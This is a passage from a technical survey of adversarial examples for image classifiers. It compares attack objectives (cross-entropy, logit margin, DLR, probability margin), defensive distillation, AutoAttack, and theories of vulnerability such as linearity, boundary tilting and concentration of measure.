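| $f_7$: smoothed version of $f_6$ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The means exclude failed attacks, so they can mislead. In the first column, the confidence margin $f_2$ has a better mean than the logit margin $f_6$, at 3.22 against 3.47, but it reached the target in only 44 per cent of cases, presumably the easier ones. Against the hardest target, its mean falls to 2.93 and its success rate to 18 per cent.

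Cross-entropy was the worst of the four objectives that always succeeded, though Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of all seven. It needed 18 to 34 per cent more distortion than the logit margin, depending on the target and the pixel method. The objectives $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_4$ did worse, often finding no adversarial example at all.

The most informative comparison is between $f_2$ and $f_6$, which apply the same formula after the softmax and before it. Moving the formula from confidences to logits raised the success rate from 44 to 100 per cent. The smoothed versions, $f_3$ and $f_7$, show the same jump, so the cause is the softmax, not the exact shape of the function. The method used to keep pixel values in range also mattered. With the logit margin, clipping inside the objective produced about 18 per cent more distortion than the change of variables, nearly as large an increase as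 switching to cross-entropy would have caused.

They also attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which classifies small colour photographs with 80 per cent accuracy, and reported the same ranking without giving the figures. The distances are best compared only within this experiment. In a later test, their finished $L_2$ attack, which uses the logit margin, had a mean distance of 1.76 for random targets on MNIST.

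Two of the seven formulas can't be correct as printed. $f_1$ has a minus sign in front of the loss, so if the loss is cross-entropy, minimising $f_1$ would push the image away from the target. $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The obvious repair would make $f_5$ equal to cross-entropy plus a constant, which has the same gradient as cross-entropy. Yet attacks using $f_5$ needed less distortion than attacks using $f_1$ with every target and pixel method, so the two must have differed by more than a constant.

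### How the softmax flattens the gradient

To explain the results, Carlini and Wagner tracked the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, using the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 between its value and the position on the line.

If the logit rises in a straight line, the confidence has to follow an S-shaped logistic curve. With two classes, and with the rival's logit ahead of the target's by $g$, the target's confidence is

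$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

and its derivative with respect to the target's logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$. At a tie this derivative is 0.25. It is 0.045 when the target is 3 behind, 0.0009 when it is 7 behind, and 0.0000008 when it is 14 behind. Raising the logit by one unit always brings the target one unit closer to winning, but at first it hardly changes the confidence.

The measured gradients were just as uneven, with an average size of about $2^{-20}$ (one millionth) near the original image and about $2^{-1}$ (one half) at the closest adversarial example.

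This is a problem for any attack that minimises a distance plus $c$ times an objective. If the distance is unsquared, moving the image by a small amount adds that amount to the distance term. The move lowers the total only if $c$ times the gradient is greater than 1, so near the original image $c$ must be about a million. The search did choose values of this size, averaging $10^6$ for $f_4$. But near the decision boundary the gradient is half a million times larger. With the same $c$, the objective outweighs the distance so heavily that the optimiser takes whatever direction lowers the objective fastest, however much distortion it adds. A much smaller $c$ would balance the two terms near the boundary, but the image would never get there. The logit margin avoids the problem because its gradient stays roughly the same size, so one value of $c$ works along the whole path.

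This accounts for $f_4$, and for the similar failures of $f_2$ and $f_3$. Carlini and Wagner also apply this explanation to cross-entropy, but it doesn't fit there because the logarithm cancels the factor $p_t$. The derivative with respect to the target's logit is therefore close to −1 at the start and shrinks only once the target becomes the most likely class, which agrees with the 100 per cent success rate of $f_1$. Their explanation would work if $f_1$ were really $1-p_t$, which would also explain the printed minus sign. But then $f_1$ and $f_4$ would have identical gradients up to a confidence of 0.5, and yet $f_4$ failed on 45 per cent of the random targets while $f_1$ never failed. The experiment shows that attacks using cross-entropy need more distortion on these networks, but the reason remains unclear.

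### Defensive distillation

A network whose confidences are extreme enough can defeat such attacks without being any harder to fool. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened confidences of a first, produced such networks. A modified softmax softens the confidences by dividing every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature. Both networks are trained with this softmax, but $T$ is set back to 1 when the second network is used.

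During training, the second network has to produce logits about $T$ times larger than usual to make up for the division, and they stay large when the division stops. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$.

Multiplying the logits (4, 2, 1) of the cat photograph by 100 gives (400, 200, 100). The predicted class is still cat, but the confidence in "dog" is now $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The derivatives of the confidences are also zero, so an attack that relies on them has no direction to follow. The targeted cross-entropy would still have a usable gradient if the software computed it directly from the logits, but software that computes the confidence first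 takes the logarithm of zero.

The original defensive distillation paper reported that attack success on MNIST fell from 91 per cent at temperature $T = 1$ to 24 per cent at $T = 5$ and 0.5 per cent at $T = 100$. Carlini and Wagner saw the same steep fall when they reran the saliency-map attack, JSMA. With their own $L_2$ attack, every attempt succeeded, and the distance needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). They also got the original L-BFGS attack to work, either by giving it the logit objective or by dividing the logits by $T$ again before the softmax.

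A failed attack may reflect a poor objective rather than a robust network. For random targets, distillation did raise the mean distance between original and adversarial inputs, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner regard these increases as marginal.

Some attacks fail against distilled networks even when gradients don't vanish. The logit version of JSMA has usable gradients but gives all classes equal weight. It rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15, and distillation magnifies such irrelevant differences. The fast gradient sign method still fails when the logits are divided by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

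### AutoAttack and an objective that ignores scale

Untargeted attacks that use cross-entropy can fail when the network is nearly certain of the true label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a defended CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. At a budget of 0.031 in the $L_\infty$ norm, almost every entry of the input gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made the same attack far more effective.

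They proposed an objective that such scaling can't affect, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). For an image with true class $y$,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attacker raises this value, which becomes positive once the network makes an error. For the cat photograph it is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, and the value stays at −0.67. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version, which also uses the fourth-largest logit, needs four.

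The next table compares DLR with three other objectives for an attacker who wants any class but cat. Each entry is how fast the objective changes as the cat, dog or fox logit rises. The probability margin in the last row, proposed later, subtracts the true class's confidence from the highest confidence among the other classes.

| Objective to raise | Logits (4, 2, 1) | Logits (40, 20, 10) |
|---|---|---|
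| Cross-entropy for "cat" | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) | below 0.00000001 in size |
| Logit margin | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| DLR | (−0.111, 0.333, −0.222) | (−0.011, 0.033, −0.022) |
| Probability margin | (−0.228, 0.198, 0.031) | below 0.00000001 in size |

The DLR entries are ten times smaller in the last column, but each logit is ten times as sensitive to the pixels, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is unchanged. DLR's gradient also points in a different direction from the logit margin's, because it lowers the fox logit, which the margin leaves out, and puts more weight on raising the dog logit than on lowering the cat logit. For attacks that take signed steps, a tiny gradient is a problem only if it rounds to zero.

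To compare objectives, Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks defended against $L_\infty$ changes, using projected gradient descent with momentum and their own variant, Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget. When progress slows, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image found so far. The figures are average robust accuracies, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

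| Solver | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either logit objective lowered the average by 4 to 5.5 points, while the better solver lowered it by less than 2. On individual networks, the logit margin was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. For networks defended against $L_2$ changes, the choice of objective made little difference.

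The effect varies widely between defences, which the averages don't show. On one network by Pang and colleagues, robust accuracy was 89.48 per cent under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00 per cent with the targeted form of DLR. On an adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues, the two figures were 44.75 and 44.28 per cent. An objective that still works when logits are extreme makes a large difference only against defences that produce such logits.

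Since no single attack was reliable, Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds. For all but one of 49 defended networks without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The Atzmon network's robust accuracy was 40.22 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 79.67 per cent under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

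Cross-entropy is still useful. It was stronger than DLR in all nine tests of defences that add randomness to the network. All of these networks were defended, so the comparisons show how an objective can make a defence look stronger than it is, but provide little evidence about how much distortion is needed to fool an undefended network.

### Objectives for targeted attacks that transfer

The targeted cross-entropy fades once the target leads. This is a drawback for an attacker who makes an adversarial example on one network to fool another, because a larger lead on the first network makes the example more likely to fool the second.

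In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) made targeted examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. They don't describe either network as defended. They tracked the logits of 50 examples as the attack proceeded. With cross-entropy, the target's lead grew quickly in the first few steps, then stayed constant as the leading logits fell together. When the attack instead raised the target's logit directly, an objective that Zhao and colleagues had proposed earlier, the lead kept growing and the examples fooled VGG-16 much more often. The logits of other classes also rose considerably, so part of the increase in the target's logit did not add to its lead.

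As a remedy, Weng and colleagues propose dividing the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy, much as Carlini and Wagner had done to revive an attack on distilled networks. With two classes and the target's logit ahead by 10, the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy with respect to that logit is about 0.00005 in size. Dividing by 5 reduces the lead to 2 in the softmax formula, which gives a gradient of 0.024, about 500 times larger. An alternative is to divide by the current gap between the two highest logits. The rescaled gap is then always 1, so the target's rescaled confidence can't exceed 0.73 however far ahead it gets. Both methods also spread the gradient over more of the rival classes, which may matter as much as the gradient's size when an attack takes signed steps.

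### A margin between confidences works after all

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, returned to an objective based on confidences. Their probability margin is the highest wrong-class confidence minus the true-class confidence, which is an untargeted form of the $f_2$ that failed so often on MNIST. Its gradient is a sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the true-class confidence and one that raises the confidence in the strongest wrong class, each weighted by the current confidence in its class. As the two confidences approach each other, the push towards all other classes disappears and the attack concentrates on the strongest wrong class.

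The comparison covered 29 adversarially trained networks: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet. With the solver held fixed, the probability margin gave the lowest robust accuracy on every network, 0.03 to 1.56 points below the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. The older objectives ranked less consistently. With ordinary projected gradient descent, cross-entropy was weaker than DLR on all the CIFAR networks but stronger on eight of the eleven ImageNet networks.

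The contrast with $f_2$ probably has two causes. Xie and colleagues fix a budget and take signed steps within it, so they have no weight $c$ to balance against a changing gradient. Their networks are also adversarially trained, and presumably aren't confident enough to flatten the softmax. On a network with logits like (40, 20, 10), the probability margin would have the same vanishing gradient as cross-entropy, as the table of gradients shows.

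Xie and colleagues also tested five of the ImageNet networks on pictures collected from the web, using the networks' own predictions on the unaltered pictures as the labels. Switching from cross-entropy to the probability margin, with the same solver, lowered the measured robustness by 1.8 to 11.1 points on the web pictures and by 1.2 to 8.4 points on the ImageNet test images. The drop was larger on the web pictures for each of the five networks.

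An attack can also change its objective as it runs. On 28 of the 29 networks that Xie and colleagues tested, an attack that alternated between objectives beat one that used only the probability margin, with the same basic solver and number of steps. Their own full attack first optimizes one of the two confidences alone, then the difference between them. Its results were within half a point of AutoAttack's, and it took about 3 per cent as long.

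### What happens along the path of an attack

All these comparisons use only the final image to evaluate an objective. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of untargeted attacks that raise the cross-entropy. Each attack took 20 steps against one of three versions of a small network that sorts greyscale pictures of clothing (the Fashion-MNIST dataset) into ten classes. One version was undefended, and the other two were adversarially trained with $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

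| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The undefended network classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. In the recorded runs at a budget of 0.1, it typically failed by the first step. Each run began by shifting every pixel at random by up to 0.1, so some of these early errors may be partly due to that shift. Even so, plain cross-entropy was clearly enough to break this network at a budget about three times the usual 8/255. Because accuracy was already zero, a better objective could only have helped the attack succeed with smaller changes.

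Durgule also measured how much the input gradient changes direction from one step to the next. On the undefended network, successive gradients pointed in moderately similar directions at first and less similar ones later. This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the target's logit rises almost linearly, because they measured that logit only along a straight line to a finished adversarial example. The gradient's direction depends on every pixel and can change even when the logit rises steadily along that line.

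Durgule's main conclusion is that the way the loss changes during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, but the study's comparison of two adversarially trained networks doesn't support this. The networks had similar loss curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by 60 points. But the loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies are only about two points apart, so one would expect similar curves.

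## The derivation from linear behaviour and its first tests

Durgule's undefended network usually failed at the first step of an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested in 2014 why one step can be enough. They argued that a network's output responds almost linearly to small input changes, and that with hundreds or thousands of inputs, many tiny responses add up to a large one. Until then, the leading guess was that deep networks are vulnerable because they are so non-linear.

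### How small changes add up

Take a score that is linear in the pixels, $s = w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$. It could be the difference between two logits. Adding a change $\eta$ to the image moves the score by $w \cdot \eta$, whatever the image shows. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, pixel $i$ can contribute at most $\epsilon |w_i|$, which it does when it changes by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The best change is therefore

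$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight and $n$ the number of inputs. (The original paper leaves the $\epsilon$ out of the first formula, evidently by mistake.)

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, each pixel contributes only 0.005, but together they move the score by 3.92 when every change matches the sign of its weight. If the signs are random instead, the contributions nearly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of $0.005 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$. The chosen direction is therefore 28 times as effective as a typical random one. For $n$ inputs with weights of size $m$, the ratio is $\epsilon m n / (\epsilon m \sqrt{n}) = \sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 for a colour thumbnail with 3,072 values.

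Suppose the correct class leads by 2. An attacker who knows the weights can erase that lead with $\epsilon = 0.051$. Random signs at $\epsilon = 0.1$ would erase it only if they matched the attacker's signs at 592 or more of the 784 pixels. The expected number of matches is 392, and the chance of reaching 592 is below one in $10^{40}$. This is why random noise had so little effect on Szegedy's digit networks.

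Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", because the score depends only on the part of the image that lines up with the weights, however faint it is compared with the rest.

### Linearising the cost of a deep network

A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score, but close to a given image its cost is roughly linear:

$$J(x+\eta) \approx J(x) + \nabla_x J \cdot \eta$$

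This is the same problem with the input gradient in place of the weights, so the solution is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, the fast gradient sign method's step. The predicted rise in the cost is $\epsilon$ times the gradient's $L_1$ norm (the sum of its entries' absolute values).

How far the approximation holds depends on the network. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to hold well because developers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but carefully tuned ones operate mostly in their nearly linear middle range. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly as the input moves towards an adversarial example, which fits this expectation.

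Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, is the cleanest test because the method is exact for it. The method lowers the correct class's lead by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ on every image, so every image with a smaller lead is misclassified. On handwritten 3s and 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent at $\epsilon = 0.25$. The other models in the table classified images into all ten classes.

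| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Errors under attack | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative network (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
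| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The first three rows match the prediction from the linear argument. One gradient calculation per image, with no search, makes a deep network misclassify nearly nine in ten images.

Goodfellow and colleagues begin by arguing that a sensible classifier should ignore changes too small for an 8-bit image file to record. That reasoning covers their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, where $\epsilon$ was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit on that network's input scale. It doesn't cover the $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on MNIST, which is about 64 grey levels. They justify 0.25 separately, arguing that MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. That value is also about four times the average distortion of 0.06 that Szegedy's slower search needed on its digit networks. The networks differed,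 so the comparison is rough, but the one-step method seems to use less computation but make a larger change. For CIFAR-10, the $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values and can't be read as a fraction of the brightness range.

The linear argument also predicts that adversarial examples fill broad regions, not the tiny scattered pockets that Szegedy's group had imagined. If the cost is nearly linear, any change with a large enough component along the gradient should cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 back and forth along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the ten logits. The curves were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong answers persisted over long stretches.

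That test covered only one digit and one direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 images and searched around each for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary is close. They then tried 100 random mixtures of those directions. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, which is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets of adversarial examples. They counted only boundary points at which every pixel was still valid. For the undefended network, at least 40 per cent of the mixtures met this condition, so much of the region may be unmeasured.

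### Averaging, generative training and RBF networks

The last three rows of the table come from tests of rival explanations. One explanation was that each network has its own quirks, which averaging several networks would cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds and averaged them. The ensemble misclassified 91.1 per cent of the digits when they attacked it as a whole and 87.9 per cent when they computed the attack from a single member, so the members must share most of their weaknesses.

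Another idea was that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to attack because they learn only to separate classes. A generative model also learns what digits look like, so it might be confident only about real ones. The MP-DBM, a generative network, misclassified 0.88 per cent of ordinary test digits but 97.5 per cent under attack. Generative training is therefore not enough by itself, though Goodfellow and colleagues say that some other form of it might still help.

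The RBF (radial basis function) network tests the role of linearity. A linear classifier's score keeps rising as the attacker pushes the input along its weights, so its confidence in the wrong answer keeps growing. Each unit of an RBF network responds strongly only near a stored centre, so the network's confidence falls as the input moves away from the centres. Its mean confidence was 60.6 per cent on ordinary digits and 1.2 per cent on the altered ones it got wrong.

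Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune" in this sense, but that is a generous description because the model misclassifies 55.4 per cent of the altered images. They don't give its error rate on unaltered digits, so it isn't clear how many of those errors the attack caused. The result shows that a different kind of response changes how confident a network is when it errs. It offers little as a remedy, because they could not train deeper versions well. Every model with enough of this fading response to resist the attack had a high error even on its training data.

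They also tried random noise as a defence. Maxout networks trained on noisy digits still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of adversarial digits, depending on the type of noise. Training on adversarial digits cut the error rate to 17.9 per cent. According to the coin-toss calculation, noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so a network learns little about that direction from noisy images.

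### Whether more pixels make a classifier easier to fool

The formula $\epsilon m n$ gives how far an attacker can move a score, but not how far the score has to move. Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the original score $w \cdot x$ also grows with $n$ if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The ratio of the attacker's change to the original score then stays constant, so extra pixels give the attacker no advantage.

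They tested this on 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as it can from both classes. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, giving over 50 times as many inputs, and added a little noise at both sizes. The error rate on ordinary digits was 2.7 per cent at both sizes. Making the classifier misread 99 per cent of the digits took an $L_2$ change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread over all the pixels, both changes come to 0.16 per pixel.

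They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights all 5,000 pixels on the right about equally. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, a change of 0.5 per pixel, and a person couldn't tell the class of that image either. The example refutes a literal reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

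Their weaker statement, that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs, still holds. Whether real networks become more vulnerable with more inputs depends on their weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that $m$ does not stay fixed as $n$ grows. Before training, developers set the weights at random, using smaller weights for units with more inputs so that signals neither explode nor die out. A common rule uses a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.0505 for 784 inputs, close to the 0.05 of the example above, and 0.0071 for 40,000 inputs. With weights of that smaller size and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker moves the score by about 28 on the large image, compared with 200 if the weights had stayed at 0.05. Under this rule, the change in score grows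 in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$.

This still favours the attacker. Random weights have no relation to the image, so their contributions to the original score mostly cancel, and the score's typical size doesn't grow with $n$. In Tanay and Griffin's classifier, the weights look like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, so the contributions to the original score add up, as the attacker's do. The two results are compatible, and it is still an open question which case a trained deep network resembles.

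Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root law for untrained fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and its assumptions fail once training starts. So the team also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. As the images got larger, the $L_1$ norm of the input gradient still grew linearly with $\sqrt{n}$ and the networks became easier to fool, although their accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same.

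Copied pixels add no information, so a network could average each block of copies and be exactly as robust as on the small image. The extra vulnerability must therefore come from the networks and how they learn, and it is evidence that they behave more like the random weights than like Tanay and Griffin's classifier. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on image size, but at that strength it had already begun to reduce accuracy.

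In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in real high-resolution photographs, which do contain extra detail. They shrank three collections of images to sizes from 64 to 400 pixels per side and trained a separate network for each size. Attacks generally became easier as the images grew. For an undefended classifier built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, the root-mean-square change that was enough for attacks to succeed on 90 per cent of pictures of vegetable seeds fell from 0.0013 to 0.0004. But that classifier resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its own number of inputs never changed, and the square-root law can't be the whole reason. The study doesn't establish whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

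### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin propose a different account of why the boundary lies so close to the images. Suppose each image consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and $b$ is always 0. The boundary $a = 0$ separates the classes and lies at a distance of 1 from both. The boundary $a + 10b = 0$ labels every image as the first does, because $b$ is always 0, but it is only $1/\sqrt{101}$, about 0.1, away from them. An attacker can move the image $(1, 0)$ to the second boundary by subtracting 0.0099 from $a$ and 0.099 from $b$. Nearly all of the change is in $b$, which never varies in real data.

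The second boundary is tilted towards a direction in which the data hardly vary, so the tilt barely affects accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculate an example in which the variance along such a direction is a millionth of the variance along the other one. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the images, but by their formulas it brings the boundary more than six times closer to the average image of each class.

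They measured the tilt on images of 3s and 7s as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. With the strongest regularisation, which keeps the weights small, the angle was about 4 degrees, and the changes that fooled the classifier were large and looked like the difference between a 3 and a 7. With the weakest regularisation, the angle was about 83 degrees, and the changes were faint and speckled, like those that fool deep networks. The classifier did best on new digits at an intermediate setting, so the strongest tilt came with overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training images.

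Tanay and Griffin therefore suggest that deep networks are also vulnerable through overfitting. One of their own experiments counts against overfitting as the general cause, because it produced a classifier that was strongly tilted yet accurate on new data. Rescaling each pixel by its variability before training reduced test error to 1.2 per cent, but the angle was about 86 degrees. Their hypothesis about deep networks also remained untested, because they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

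Tanay and Griffin reject the linear explanation, but tilting fits it fairly well. Goodfellow's formula does not explain why the attacker's $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ would exceed the correct class's lead. Large weights on inputs that contribute little to the lead, like the 10 in front of $b$, would explain it.

### Where one step fails and many succeed

If a network were truly linear, many small steps would gain nothing over one large step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) challenges the linear account on the grounds that attacks with many steps work better than attacks with one, which suggests that non-linearity close to the image matters.

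The most extreme cases come from a form of adversarial training that uses only one-step attacks to save computation. *SORA* (2026), a paper on such training, reports that within a few passes through the data, accuracy under many-step attacks can drop to zero while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and it depends on the budget. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that it can occur at a budget of 7 in networks trained from scratch, whereas in the paper's own fine-tuning of pretrained networks it became a problem at 16.

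A simple curve shows how a network can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that moving a distance $r$ along the gradient raises the cost by $60r(0.1 - r)$, and the budget is 0.1. The slope at the start is 6, so the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.6 at the edge of the budget, but the actual rise there is zero. An attacker who takes small steps stops near the top of the curve, at $r = 0.05$, where the cost is 0.15 higher. One-step training can lower the cost by bending the network's output in this way, which makes the gradient misleading without making the network robust. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) lists one remedy that targets the bend directly, ELLE, which encourages the cost to stay linear around each image.

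These networks are defended, and were trained to resist attacks that take a single linear step. They show that a network can be both vulnerable and sharply curved, so vulnerability doesn't require near-linear behaviour. But they are weak evidence about undefended networks, whose training doesn't reward such curvature. In undefended networks, one step already causes most of the errors, and further steps mainly reduce how much the input has to change.

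### Large gradients rather than straight boundaries

"Linearity" is used to mean either that the output changes at a steady rate along a line or that it changes quickly, meaning the input gradient is large. For a given perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the predicted increase in loss, $\epsilon \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$, depends only on the size of the gradient. Whether that prediction is accurate depends on how steady the rate of change is.

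Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured gradients on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Swin-B is a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet-50. The attack is AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean $L_1$ norm of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Undefended | 76.35% | 0% | 3,013 |
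| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 57 |
| Swin-B | Undefended | 84.84% | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37 |

A correlation like this could have several causes, and the norm is an imperfect measure because multiplying all the logits by a constant changes it without changing any prediction. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore reduced the norm directly, training a Swin network only on ordinary photographs with an added penalty on the $L_1$ norm of the gradient. Its robust accuracy was 51.58 per cent, compared with 56.12 per cent for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Shrinking the gradient at the unaltered images gave over 90 per cent of the benefit of adversarial training, although the network was never trained on attacked images. This is the best evidence that the first-order term accounts for most of the vulnerability.

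The same penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU units, whose ordinary accuracy collapsed during training, and worked once smoother units replaced them. This is plausibly because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump at every kink, so its value at the image doesn't reliably predict its value nearby. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had used gradient penalties successfully on small ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, so kinks alone don't fully explain the failure.

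The other property, straightness, is a weaker explanation. Paiton and colleagues measured how sharply decision boundaries bend and found that adversarial training makes them flatter. If undefended networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, adversarial training should make the boundaries more curved. Linearity does make a shallow linear model vulnerable, since it can't keep its score constant around each training image and still separate the classes. A network with hidden layers can do both, as Goodfellow and colleagues themselves note, so for deep networks the question is why ordinary training leaves the gradients so large.

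The linear argument does not explain why the gradients are as large as they are. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They observed that the last few points of test accuracy came with a considerable increase in the gradients, and that stopping training early made networks less vulnerable. During training, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. The training loss does not reflect that growth because it is computed only on the training images.

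## Theorems on high-dimensional inputs and simplified networks

If ordinary training causes the large input gradients, a different training method should be able to shrink them, but some theorems limit how much this can help, because for certain kinds of data every classifier has errors close to most inputs. Other theorems concern networks that are vulnerable before training starts, or training that produces a fragile network even though a robust one exists. All of these theorems replace real images or networks with something simple enough to analyse, so how much they explain depends on what the replacement leaves out.

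### Concentration on a sphere

Take a sphere of radius 1 and cut it in half at the equator. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, 53 per cent of the surface lies either in the southern half or within 0.06 of it. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a colour thumbnail, that share is at least 99.7 per cent. The second figure comes from a lower bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use for a half sphere in $n$ dimensions widened by a distance $\epsilon$:

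$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}$$

With $n = 3072$ and $\epsilon = 0.06$, the exponent is −5.53 and the subtracted term is 0.0025.

The squares of a point's coordinates add up to one, so each square averages $1/n$ and a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, here 0.018. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates, so a height of 0.06 is rare because it is more than three times the typical size. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

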